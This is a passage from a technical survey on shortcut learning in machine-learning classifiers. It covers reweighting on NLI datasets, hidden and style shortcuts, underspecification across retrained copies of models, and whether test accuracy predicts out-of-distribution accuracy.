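Reweighting reduced the associations without eliminating them, and the reduction on SNLI was modest. But MultiNLI had little imbalance to begin with, and reweighting raised it from 2.2 to 8.4 points, so Serrano and colleagues didn't train on the reweighted version.

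Models trained on the reweighted data had about the same validation accuracy as before, and most were still biased. RoBERTa still showed bias on SNLI (p ≤ 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴) and the Quora questions (p ≤ 1.2 × 10⁻⁵), but there was no longer significant evidence of bias on QNLI. To test whether pretraining caused the remaining bias, Serrano and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older kind of network, from scratch. These showed strong evidence of bias on all three reweighted datasets, so pretraining can't be the only cause. On the Quora questions, the evidence was stronger after reweighting than before.

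A p-value measures the strength of the evidence for a gap in accuracy, not the gap's size. With many test examples, even a small gap can produce a tiny p-value, so these results don't show how much the remaining bias lowers accuracy. The gap may also have other causes. Serrano and colleagues point out that "favorite" usually goes with the neutral label in SNLI, because a photo caption rarely reveals what somebody likes. Examples that pair "favorite" with another label may be of lower quality, which would make them harder for any classifier.

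### Why balancing single words is not enough

The counts for "nobody" show one limit of reweighting. If "nobody" were the only word to balance, each of the 13 exceptions would need about 364 times the weight of a contradiction. The classifier would still train on only 13 different sentences in which the word appears with another label, and it could memorise them. Serrano and colleagues suggest that this lack of variety is one reason for the remaining bias.

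Heavy weights also create new associations. Every other word and phrase in those 13 sentences gains the same weight, so whatever those sentences have in common becomes a stronger cue. This may help explain why word pairs became less balanced. Schwartz and Stanovsky described the same problem with "very good" and "not bad", where balancing the individual words left the pairs predictive. Serrano and colleagues measured the balance of 200 randomly chosen pairs in each dataset, but didn't test whether the classifiers relied on those pairs.

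A developer who balanced words one at a time would face the same problem at each step, because new weights could undo the balance of the words already treated. Serrano and colleagues avoided this by balancing thousands of words together, but pairs of words still carried information about the label. Alavi's guarantee about worst-group accuracy doesn't apply here, because reweighting leaves every sentence unchanged instead of randomising the shortcut. Random edits are also hard to make in text, because swapping a word such as "nobody" often changes the correct label.

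### Moving from a known shortcut to a hidden one

Other methods change how the classifier learns from examples that contain a known shortcut. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, tested whether such methods lead a classifier to the core feature or just to another shortcut. They built six tasks with two labels. Three used sequences of numbers and three used sentences, and each had two planted shortcuts:

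- the targeted shortcut was a particular word or number that went with one label;
- the hidden shortcut was a match between the two inputs, such as the same last number in both sequences.

BERT was trained in the standard way and with three methods meant to reduce its reliance on the targeted shortcut. Reweighting gives less weight to examples whose labels the shortcut predicts. Product of experts trains the classifier jointly with a model that uses only the shortcut, so that the classifier learns what the shortcut misses. Confidence regularisation trains the classifier to be less certain on examples whose labels the shortcut predicts.

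The next table compares standard training with reweighting. The first two columns of results show how often the classifier's answer agreed with each shortcut, where 50% means it ignored the shortcut. The last column shows accuracy on examples that contain neither shortcut.

| Task | Agrees with targeted shortcut | Agrees with hidden shortcut | Accuracy without shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the first numbers | 98.6% → 50.1% | 53.4% → 59.0% | 94.5% → 94.0% |
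| Compare two sums | 97.8% → 49.9% | 60.6% → 90.4% | 83.0% → 80.1% |
| Check divisibility of sums | 97.9% → 50.1% | 68.7% → 99.5% | 49.9% → 49.9% |
| Tell synonyms from antonyms | 90.2% → 48.6% | 75.0% → 99.9% | 67.6% → 67.1% |
| Evaluate "and" and "or" | 84.7% → 49.2% | 63.7% → 90.4% | 100.0% → 99.7% |
| Work out what a pronoun refers to | 92.4% → 47.4% | 72.7% → 100.0% | 50.2% → 51.1% |

A developer who knew only about the targeted shortcut would conclude that reweighting had worked, because the classifier no longer followed that shortcut. But in all six tasks, reliance on the hidden shortcut rose and accuracy without shortcuts hardly improved. Product of experts also increased reliance on the hidden shortcut in all six. Confidence regularisation did so in only three, although the paper describes the increase as consistent. A newer model, DeBERTa-large, gave similar results.

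Gradient starvation is a plausible explanation. Once training discounts the targeted shortcut, the gradient for every other cue grows, and the hidden shortcut may be easier to learn than the core feature. BERT switched almost completely to the hidden shortcut on the divisibility and pronoun tasks, where it couldn't learn the core feature at all. Classifiers trained on UrbanCars switched between backgrounds and objects in the same way.

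Ravichander and colleagues also ran the experiment without the hidden shortcut to see whether BERT would then learn the task. Reweighting raised accuracy from 86.7% to 95.5% on the task of comparing the first numbers, but accuracy stayed near 50% on the divisibility and pronoun tasks. Removing a shortcut therefore helps only if the classifier can learn the core feature.

### Style and subject as shortcuts

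Many planted text shortcuts are single words, which developers can search for. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) planted seven kinds of shortcut, some much harder to spot. They used Yelp reviews, short comments labelled with emotions, and beer reviews. Each shortcut became more common as the rating or emotion label increased. In the Yelp reviews, the chance of adding "honestly" rose from 0% for one star to 100% for five. They reversed the pattern in a second test set.

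For the category shortcut, the researchers added a sentence saying that the writer was in a particular country or city. The test data used different place names from the training data, so a classifier had to recognise the category to exploit the shortcut. For the style shortcuts, a language model rewrote the texts in formal or casual language, or in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway. For the concept shortcuts, the task was to predict the rating of a beer's palate, and they attached a review of a different aspect, such as its aroma.

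The table shows how many points of macro F1 were lost when the pattern reversed. Macro F1 averages the scores for each label, which combine how often the classifier is right when it assigns that label and what share of the label's examples it finds. The first five rows are for emotions and the last two are for beer.

| Shortcut | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "honestly" | 48.1 | 32.0 | 22.9 |
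| Any of 15 similar phrases | 33.7 | 8.4 | 19.1 |
| Country or city | 42.7 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Formal or casual language | 49.1 | 35.9 | 31.5 |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway | 45.1 | 31.3 | 36.7 |
| Mention of aroma or appearance | 12.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Opinion of the aroma | 21.1 | 2.5 | 22.6 |

The Llama models, which are much larger than BERT, largely ignored the place names but still relied heavily on style. Greater size didn't always help. When Zhou and colleagues reversed the two style shortcuts in Yelp reviews, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 lost 10.0 and 13.4 points, while the 7-billion-parameter version lost 3.0 and 5.4.

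Three methods designed to resist shortcuts also had uneven results. One of them, A2R, selects the sentences that matter for the label and ignores the others. It lost only 0.4 points on the Yelp place names, which were confined to one sentence. On the two style shortcuts, it lost 32.0 and 36.2 points, more than BERT did. A developer who tested A2R only with place names would greatly overestimate its robustness.

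All these language models are several generations old. The rewriting may also have changed the correct label of some middling reviews. Zhou and colleagues planted each shortcut on its own, so their results don't show what happens when style, wording and subject compete.

### Which of two features a classifier follows

Other experimenters trained classifiers on data in which two features coincided perfectly, to see which one the classifiers would learn. In one case, every training text was either Spanish code or English prose, so the language and the content predicted the label equally well. They then tested the classifier, a small language model called Qwen3-1.7B, on English code and Spanish prose, and found that it had learned to sort the texts by language.

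They repeated this for 663 pairs drawn from 37 features and gave each feature a single strength score. The difference between two scores predicts, in log-odds, how strongly the classifier will favour one feature over the other, which fits the additive rule. To test the scores, they calculated them without a given pair and then predicted which of its features the classifier would favour. They were right for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuned models and 96.5% with probes, which are simple linear classifiers trained on a model's internal activations.

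The strongest features included the language of the text and spellings that replace letters with digits. Lying and sycophancy were among the weakest, so a classifier meant to detect either could easily learn another feature that coincided with it in training. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually made a fine-tuned model rely on it more but barely affected the probes.

A feature's strength also depends on the training method. Rankings of features by strength agreed only moderately between fine-tuned models and probes (a rank correlation of 0.63). In some cases, the direction of the pairing also changed which feature the model learned. When confident texts were happy and hedged texts were sad, the model learned mood, but with the pairing reversed, it learned confidence.

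It is unclear how far these scores apply to more than two features. In a test with six features, the ranking from pairs didn't carry over straightforwardly. Combining cues may also reduce a classifier's reliance on a strong one, as in *MiMu*, where adding watermarks to images reduced reliance on the background. The strength scores come from experiments that relied heavily on AI tools, and the experimenters thought it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions was wrong.

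### Checking which cues a classifier uses

Most of these tests require researchers to choose the cues in advance. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false. The system keeps patterns whose association with a label also appears in a separate part of the data. Another language model then rewrites examples to remove a pattern while preserving their meaning, and the researchers measure how much the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

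On MultiNLI, the search produced ten patterns, including several forms of word overlap, negation in the hypothesis and hypothesis length. The rewriting test confirmed that BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six. One pattern paired "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. It multiplied the odds of the associated label by ten in the data, but neither model relied on it. A strong association in the data is therefore not enough to show that a classifier uses it as a shortcut.

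When an example in the rewriting test contained several patterns, the system usually removed them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on what any one pattern contributes. On the online comments in CivilComments, all ten patterns passed this joint test for both models, but only nine passed for BERT when the system removed one pattern at a time.

After standard training, RoBERTa did better than BERT on HANS (74.5% against 52.4%) but worse on CivilComments, where its worst-group accuracy was 55.7% and BERT's was 59.0%. The best remedy depended on the task. A version of product of experts raised BERT's HANS score to 65.0%, more than any other method. On CivilComments, retraining the final layer worked best, raising BERT's worst-group accuracy to 71.8%. This retraining used groups defined by the discovered patterns, which required no hand labelling. Earlier work with hand-labelled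 groups had reached 70.1%.

*UNMASK* is recent, but BERT and RoBERTa date from 2018 and 2019. The results show that the method can find shortcuts, but they don't measure how much current models rely on them.

### Shortcuts in judgements of AI answers

Developers now use language models to judge which of two answers is better, and they train reward models to score answers. Both are classifiers, and their training or test data can contain several shortcuts at once. Ravuru and Srivastava searched for such shortcuts in RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which each prompt comes with preferred and rejected answers.

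They found different patterns in different parts of the benchmark. In the part that tests whether an answer stays on topic, length and formatting were typical of rejected answers. In a part designed to have no clear winner, length also predicted which answer was preferred. In the mathematics questions, an opening in the style of a teacher predicted the preferred answer, and in the questions about facts, section headings helped predict the preference. In the safety questions, an apologetic refusal multiplied the odds of the label associated with it by 161.

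Some of these may not be shortcuts. Refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request, so a judge that rewards refusals may be using the core feature. Length and formatting are clearer examples of shortcuts, and they are likely to occur together because long answers have more room for lists and headings. A judge that stopped favouring one could still favour the other.

Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test whether any reward model or judge relies on these patterns. The experiments on feature strength offer some direct evidence, though on a small scale. After training on preferences in which quality and style coincided, a reward model in those experiments favoured the same features as the classifiers had.

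## Retraining studies: same test accuracy, different behaviour

The experiments so far changed the data or the training method. In a retraining study, researchers keep the data, architecture and settings fixed and train the same model many times, changing only the random seed. The seed determines the random choices in training, mainly the initial weights and the order of the examples. The researchers then compare the copies on ordinary test data and on stress tests, which are inputs chosen to reveal a particular weakness. All copies learn from the same examples, so the training data can't explain differences in their stress-test results. Test accuracy can't explain them either if it is nearly equal across the copies.

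### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times from the same pretrained weights, varying only the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. The models' accuracy on held-out MultiNLI data ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two models gave the same answer on 93.1% of examples on average.

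The copies differed far more on HANS, the inference test in which word overlap is misleading for half the pairs. The table covers pairs whose hypothesis rearranges words from the premise but doesn't follow from it.

| Type of sentence | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 points |
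| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 points |
| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 points |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 point |

HANS has about 1,000 pairs of each type, so random variation in the choice of pairs would change a score by only a point or two. The exception is passive pairs, such as "The student was stopped by the doctor" and "The student stopped the doctor", which every copy failed. Where overlap suggested the right answer, every copy scored at least 93% in each of the three main categories.

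Later work found that the copies differ in strategy as well as in score. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups among the 100, one that uses syntax and one that treats a sentence more like an unordered bag of words. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that fine-tuned models fall into separate basins, which are regions of low loss in the space of possible weights. Models in one basin tended to rely on word overlap, while those in a second did better on HANS. Models near the edge of the second basin behaved a little more like the overlap models, so the boundary is gradual.

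### Why shortcuts of similar salience produce a spread

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the training loss has many equally good local minima, so small random differences determine which one the model reaches. Under the additive rule, this could happen because the core feature and the shortcut agree on most training examples, where the loss depends on their combined weight. How that weight is split between them matters mainly in the flip group, which is small, so randomness in training can shift weight from one to the other with little change in the overall loss.

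Suppose the margin in the flip group is the core weight minus the shortcut weight, plus a term that varies between inputs with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the difference between the weights varies between copies with a standard deviation of 0.5. We can compare copies two standard deviations above and below the average:

- If the weights are equal on average, the differences are 1 and −1, and the copies are right on 84% and 16% of the flip group.
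- If the shortcut outweighs the core feature by 3 on average, the differences are −2 and −4, and the copies are right on about 2% and 0%.

The same randomness produces a gap of 68 points near a tie and 2 points when the shortcut dominates. This would account for the results on both the swapped sentences and the passives, although McCoy and colleagues didn't measure the weights. If the flip group is 1% of the test data, even the 68-point gap changes test accuracy by only 0.7 points.

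With several shortcuts, near ties become more likely because each combination of wrong shortcuts has its own margin. In Alavi's example with three shortcuts, one of the eight groups had a margin of only 0.03. If a deep network's margins varied slightly around these values from copy to copy, the answers for most groups would stay the same, but some copies would get the group with the 0.03 margin right and others would get it wrong.

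Rules have also been observed competing during training, which is consistent with this explanation. In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), language models could generalise by a hierarchical rule, based on sentence structure, or a linear one, based on word order. Training loss and test accuracy were consistent across seeds, but only some runs settled on a single rule. Others oscillated between the two, so the out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy of those runs depended on when training stopped.

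### Underspecification and structural failure

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the general problem. A training procedure receives data from a distribution *P* and returns a predictor *f* from a class of possible predictors, *F*. The predictor's risk is its expected loss on new data from the same distribution:

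*R*(*f*) = E[loss(*f*(*X*), *Y*)], with inputs *X* and labels *Y* drawn from *P*.

Let *F*\* be the set of predictors that the procedure could return with nearly the lowest risk. The procedure is underspecified if *F*\* contains many distinct predictors. This matters for deployment when those predictors behave differently on data from another source, because a test on data from *P* can't identify the better ones.

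A simple epidemic model shows how much predictions can differ between settings that fit the same data equally well. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is the transmission rate and *D* is how many days a person stays infectious. From early case counts, we can estimate only this rate, not β and *D* separately. The rate is 0.2 per day both with β = 0.3 and *D* = 10 and with β = 0.7 and *D* = 2, but the first setting predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak and the second predicts about 5%.

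D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the most accurate predictor on data from the training source must use the shortcut. One of their examples is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. The ink may reflect information that isn't otherwise in the image, so ignoring it could lower test accuracy. In that case, all well-trained copies of the classifier would rely on the ink.

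In the earlier worked example with two independent shortcuts, the most accurate classifier needs both, so its failure under shift is structural. In the six film reviews, by contrast, punctuation and recommendation fit the labels equally well, so the training data don't determine which one a classifier uses. A developer can therefore require the classifier to ignore punctuation without losing test accuracy.

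### Retraining in vision, medicine and language

D'Amour and colleagues retrained models for several applications and checked whether stress-test results varied widely between copies, whether test accuracy predicted this variation, and whether it reflected systematic differences between the copies. The table gives the figures they reported for the whole set of copies. "SD" is the standard deviation between copies.

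| Task and model | Copies | Test performance | Stress-test performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, ResNet-50 | 50 | 75.9% (SD 0.1) | Pixelated: 19.7% (SD 2.4); altered contrast: 9.1% (SD 0.8) |
| Photographs, BiT | 30 | 86.2% (SD 0.1) | Pixelated: 55.5% (SD 0.8); altered contrast: 46.2% (SD 1.9) |
| Sentence similarity, BERT | 100 | 0.87 to 0.90 | Gender correlation: 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Pronouns, BERT | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% | Gender correlation: 0.26 to 0.51 |

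BiT is a larger image network, pretrained on about 300 million images. Gender correlation measures how closely a model's associations between occupations and women or men follow US employment statistics. It measures reliance on a shortcut rather than accuracy. Some copies of the sentence-similarity models followed the stereotype strongly and others much less, though they performed almost equally well on the task.

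The researchers also fine-tuned the 100 BERT models on MultiNLI, using a larger version of BERT than McCoy and colleagues had. Accuracy on MultiNLI ranged from 83.4% to 84.4%, but the range was much wider on most stress tests. A model's rank on MultiNLI was almost unrelated to its rank on HANS (rank correlation 0.07). The correlation was higher for text with spelling errors (0.40 and 0.43 on two versions of the test). Scores on different stress tests were also mostly weakly correlated, so a model that resisted one shortcut didn't necessarily resist another.

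The medical results are similar but less conclusive. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in retinal photographs varied more in performance on a camera type absent from training than on the standard test data. The test for the new camera used only 287 images, but the difference in variation was statistically significant (p = 0.007). Two copies with similar calibration on the four familiar cameras had markedly different calibration on the fifth.

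The accuracy of ten copies of a skin-condition classifier varied more within some skin types than overall. Accuracy varies more by chance in smaller groups, and the variation seemed larger than chance would explain in only one of the four skin types tested (p = 0.03). With four comparisons, one such result is weak evidence, and D'Amour and colleagues call it exploratory.

The clinical-records model predicted acute kidney injury in hospital patients up to 48 hours ahead. The 15 copies differed in both their seed (five seeds) and their type of recurrent network (three types). Their test scores, which combine precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of cases found), ranged from 34.6 to 36.6 on a normalised scale. Scores fell and became more spread out under the stress test, which shifted the recorded time of day and removed laboratory tests unrelated to the diagnosis.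 Even when two copies differed only in their seed, the stress test mostly changed their decisions on different patients or at different times. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time stamp did equally well on the test data.

Copied cues cause the same problem in linear models. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure from genetic data. Many genetic variants are near duplicates, so each predictor used one variant from each cluster of similar ones. The choice of variants barely affected accuracy on British test data but affected accuracy much more for people classified as non-British. The rank correlation between the predictors' accuracies on the two groups was only 0.135.

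### How much of the spread is chance

Some of the difference between copies on any finite test set is sampling noise. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The best and worst copies differed by 1.4 percentage points in accuracy on the full test set. When Jordan split the test set in half, the copies in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so most of the difference between copies was luck.

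A developer who retrains a model many times and keeps the copy with the best test score may therefore gain almost nothing, even on new data from the same source. Jordan does report real differences between copies when the test data come from a different distribution or when training is unstable. The swapped sentences in HANS come from a different distribution, and their range of 66 points is far too large to be sampling noise.

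### Models trained to be different

Retraining with different random seeds finds only the solutions that training tends to reach. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, searched more widely by training several models together and penalising them for relying on the same evidence. For each training image, they calculated every model's input gradient, which shows how the model's output changes with each pixel. The penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between two models' gradients, which is zero when the gradients are at right angles. A second penalty keeps the gradients close to the ways natural images vary. Without it, the models could avoid the first penalty by relying on different isolated pixels.

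They tested the method on collages of four small pictures, showing a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. Each picture predicted the label perfectly in training, but only one remained informative at test time. Models trained the standard way reached 99.8% accuracy when that picture was the digit and about 50%, or chance, when it was any of the others. They then trained eight models to differ from one another and fine-tuned them. The best model for each picture reached 99.7% for the digit, 90.9% for the house number, 81.4% for the clothing and 67.4% for the vehicle. These accuracies are close to those of models trained directly on data from each test condition.

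The collages show that a task can be underspecified even when results vary little between seeds. Standard training consistently learned the handwritten digit, although three other pictures predicted the label equally well. Similarly, an equally accurate model that handles passives could exist despite the uniform failure on them in HANS, because training may favour the same solution every time.

The same thing happened on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides from several hospitals. Teney and colleagues kept most of a trained network fixed and retrained only the final layer. Across different seeds, accuracy on new hospitals averaged 68.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. They then trained 12 final layers to differ from one another, and the best one averaged 81.6% across repeated experiments. The fixed part of the network had extracted useful features that the standard final layer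 did not use.

Reaching that 81.6% required labelled images from the new hospitals, because accuracy on the original hospitals didn't identify the right model. Teney and colleagues conclude that selecting a model for out-of-distribution data by test accuracy requires further assumptions. Test accuracy and out-of-distribution accuracy could still be correlated across different architectures, but that has to be checked. Labelling a small sample of the new data can help a lot. In their experiment, accuracy on 1% of the images from the new hospitals, fewer than 1,000, had a correlation of 0.9987 with accuracy on the rest.

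Teney and colleagues also propose a measure of how underspecified a task is. They take the largest set of models that fit the training and validation data but disagree with each other on almost every OOD input, and measure the fraction of all possible models, by volume, that this set contains. The definition is too strict to apply literally. With two labels, no set of three models could qualify, because at least two of them must give the same answer to any input. In their experiments, they use a looser requirement, that the models rely on different evidence.

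### Does pretraining or scale narrow the spread?

In D'Amour and colleagues' image experiments, BiT, which was pretrained on more data, was more accurate than ResNet-50 on every stress test, but its accuracy did not consistently vary less between copies. On pixelated images, the standard deviation was 0.8 points for BiT and 2.4 for ResNet-50, but on images with altered contrast it was 1.9 for BiT and 0.8 for ResNet-50. All the BiT copies started from the same pretrained network, so the experiment does not measure any variation that pretraining would add.

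Pretraining can add a lot of variation in behaviour. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. For each task, they then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times as a reward model, giving 25 reward models per task and size. Test accuracy was similar across these reward models. For judging summaries, it averaged 71.4% at the largest size, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

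The copies disagreed much more when choosing the best of 16 new answers. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different answers more than half the time, at every model size, on both summaries and assistant dialogue. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more, even at larger sizes. Averaging the scores of several models reduced the errors, especially when their pretraining seeds differed, but it couldn't remove errors that all the models shared, such as scoring overly long summaries too highly.

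Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, studied pretraining seeds on a larger scale but with much smaller models. They pretrained 278 networks on artificial statements about city locations, such as the distance between two cities. They then fine-tuned the networks to calculate angles between cities in the same region, and the OOD test mixed cities from two regions. The final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but OOD accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Of the 27 networks with the lowest loss, only 2 were among the 15 that generalised best. In most cases, the fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed.

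To test what caused the difference, they trained a poor network to imitate a good one's internal representation, which raised its OOD accuracy to about 28%. Training it to imitate the good network's outputs left it at 7%. Imitating internal representations also raised OOD accuracy from 25.6% to 40.3% in a 160-million-parameter model from Pythia, a family of language models. This is good evidence that two models with similar outputs can carry different information into fine-tuning, although the city task has no planted shortcut.

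Other recent studies confirm that seeds still matter, but they measure different things:

- *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that the order of the data and the initial weights didn't affect test accuracy. Changing either often moved OOD accuracy by at least 10 points, and by more than 90 in the most extreme case.
- *Physics of Language Models* (2025) pretrained models with 1.3 billion parameters using eight seeds. Accuracy on many benchmarks varied widely, while the models' ability to predict ordinary text was relatively stable.
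- *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured the share of inputs for which a proof guarantees that small changes won't alter the answer. Across ten seeds, this share had a standard deviation of 28.8 points.
- *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) varied only the seed while fine-tuning a language model. The variation between runs was about twice the sampling error that researchers usually report.

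On some tasks, test accuracy itself varies with the random seed. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned a language model with five seeds and found that accuracy on COPA, a test of causal reasoning, had a variance of 12.8, or a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. Results on such tasks don't show that models with equal test accuracy behave differently, because the models' test accuracies differ.

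Scale can still reduce reliance on a shortcut. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) found that, on average, larger BERT models relied less on word overlap. But separately trained copies of a larger model can still differ in how much they rely on it. None of these studies repeatedly pretrained a model with more than 3 billion parameters, so we don't know whether copies of the much larger models of 2026 differ less.

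### From stress tests to deployment

Researchers choose stress tests because they expect models to fail them. The spread in scores on such a test measures how much copies of a model differ on those inputs, but not how often the inputs occur in use. If two copies of BERT differ by 66 points on swapped sentences and not at all on other inputs, their overall accuracy differs by 0.3 points when swapped sentences make up 0.5% of the inputs, and by 13 points when they make up 20%.

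The spread describes what might happen if a developer trained the model again. It therefore isn't a probability distribution over deployment accuracy, which also depends on the inputs the model receives. The gap between the best and worst copies is also hard to compare across studies, because it grows with the number of copies. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected gap is about 3 standard deviations for 10 copies and 5 for 100.

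D'Amour and colleagues advise treating a stress-test result as applying only to one trained model, rather than to its architecture or training method. A developer who retrains a deployed classifier, for example to fix an unrelated fault, would need to repeat the stress tests even if test accuracy stayed the same.

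## Comparisons of many models: does test accuracy predict accuracy elsewhere?

Test accuracy often predicts out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy very well across models that differ widely in architecture, size or amount of training data, and whose test accuracies are many points apart. Developers often choose between such models. Retrained copies of one model have almost the same test accuracy, so we can't use it to predict which copy will do better on other data.

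### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues compared more than 3,000 trained models. For each pair of data sources, they trained models on the first source, then measured each model's accuracy on held-out data from that source and on data from the second. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the points often lay close to a straight line, a pattern researchers call accuracy on the line.

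The line is straightest on a probit scale, which converts an accuracy into the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1, 97.7% becomes 2 and 99.9% becomes about 3. The scale stretches differences near 100%, so an improvement from 98% to 99% is about 11 times as large on it as one from 50% to 51%.

The table gives R², the share of the variation in probit OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

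| Training data | OOD data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | CIFAR-10.2, a re-creation of the dataset | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, with images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a re-creation of the dataset | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW (satellite images, 2002–2013) | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
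| iWildCam (wildlife photographs), pretrained models | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

These values correspond to correlations between 0.73 and more than 0.99. On CIFAR-10, logistic regression and nearest-neighbour classifiers followed the same line as deep networks. Changing a model's size, regularisation, training length or amount of training data only moved it along this line. The FMoW result is especially strong evidence for trusting test accuracy, because its OOD figure is accuracy in the worst region rather than an average.

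Miller and colleagues also cite earlier work in which many methods designed for robustness, including data augmentation and distributionally robust optimisation, did no better than standard training on several of these shifts. Choosing the model with the highest test accuracy is a sensible rule for a developer who expects this kind of shift.

### A good ranking with a large drop

Even when a line fits the models' accuracies and test accuracy ranks them correctly, OOD accuracy can be far below test accuracy. Suppose probit OOD accuracy is 0.7 times probit test accuracy, a slope that Miller and colleagues used in a simulation. Models with test accuracies of 80%, 95% and 99% then have OOD accuracies of 72.2%, 87.5% and 94.8%. The best model's error rate is about five times as high on the OOD data as on the test data. Predicting OOD accuracy therefore requires knowing the slope, which can't be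 calculated from test accuracy alone.

The line was also weak or absent in some of their comparisons:

- On Camelyon17, the tissue slides, models with 95% test accuracy ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% on slides from a new hospital. Averaging ten training runs of each model didn't remove this variation, and neither did pretraining on ImageNet. Strong data augmentation reduced it.
- When they added random noise to CIFAR-10 images, R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise varied across pixels in the same way as the images themselves.
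- On iWildCam, pretrained models followed a different line from models trained from scratch, so two models with equal test accuracy could have different expected OOD accuracies. A different division of the data into training and test sets also weakened the relationship.

Miller and colleagues formally conjecture a linear trend only for particular pairs of datasets, and only for models trained in the standard way on the training source alone. They don't claim that every shift produces one.

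### Why a line can appear

They explain the line with a simple model. Two equally common classes form round clusters centred on *μ* and −*μ*, with a standard deviation of σ in every direction. In the OOD data, the centre *μ* becomes α*μ* + β*Δ*, where *Δ* is a random vector of length 1, and the standard deviation becomes γσ.

Take a linear classifier whose weights *θ* also have length 1. Its probit test accuracy is *θ*·*μ*/σ, and its probit OOD accuracy is

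(α/γ) × (*θ*·*μ*/σ) + (β/γσ) × (*θ*·*Δ*).

The first part is the probit test accuracy multiplied by α/γ, a slope that is the same for every classifier. The second part depends on the angle between the classifier's weights and the random direction. When inputs have many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so this part is close to zero and all the classifiers lie near one line. The possible deviation from the line shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of dimensions.

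The argument holds only if the shift is unrelated to what the classifiers learned. If a shortcut reverses, the centres move along a direction that the classifiers use, and the second part is no longer small. The second part also differs between classifiers, because some rely on the shortcut more than others. Miller and colleagues explain that the argument also fails when an adversary chooses the direction of the shift after seeing the models. A shortcut can have this effect without an adversary, because training has already made the weights depend on it.

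### When the best models do worse elsewhere

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for cases where higher test accuracy goes with lower out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. They were responding partly to a large comparison by Wenzel and colleagues, who had plotted OOD accuracy against test accuracy. Those plots showed rising lines, vertical lines (equal test accuracy but different OOD accuracy), flat lines (poor OOD accuracy for every model) and shapeless clouds, but never a falling line.

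Their main experiment used Camelyon17 and ten image networks pretrained with different seeds. They retrained each network's final layer with ten seeds and for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. Within nearly every network, the classifiers with higher test accuracy tended to do worse on the new hospital, although their test accuracies covered only a narrow range. They then trained more final layers to rely on different evidence from one another. This widened the range, and some of these layers had lower test accuracy and higher OOD accuracy. Across the wider range, OOD accuracy first rose with test accuracy and then fell.

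They then showed how a comparison can miss this. When they kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the falling trends disappeared and the points formed a vertical line like the one Wenzel and colleagues had found. A study that discards every model below the best test accuracy has the same problem, because it removes the models that would reveal a trade-off.

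Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns, where OOD accuracy falls as test accuracy rises, to varying degrees on four of five other datasets. On Waterbirds and on a dataset with a shift over time, the point in training with the best test accuracy was often a poor choice for OOD accuracy. The same trade-off appeared between training methods. They say it is difficult to estimate how common such cases are, and in the Camelyon17 experiment they retrained only final layers. The results are good evidence that a developer can't assume OOD accuracy rises with test accuracy, but they don't show how often it falls instead.

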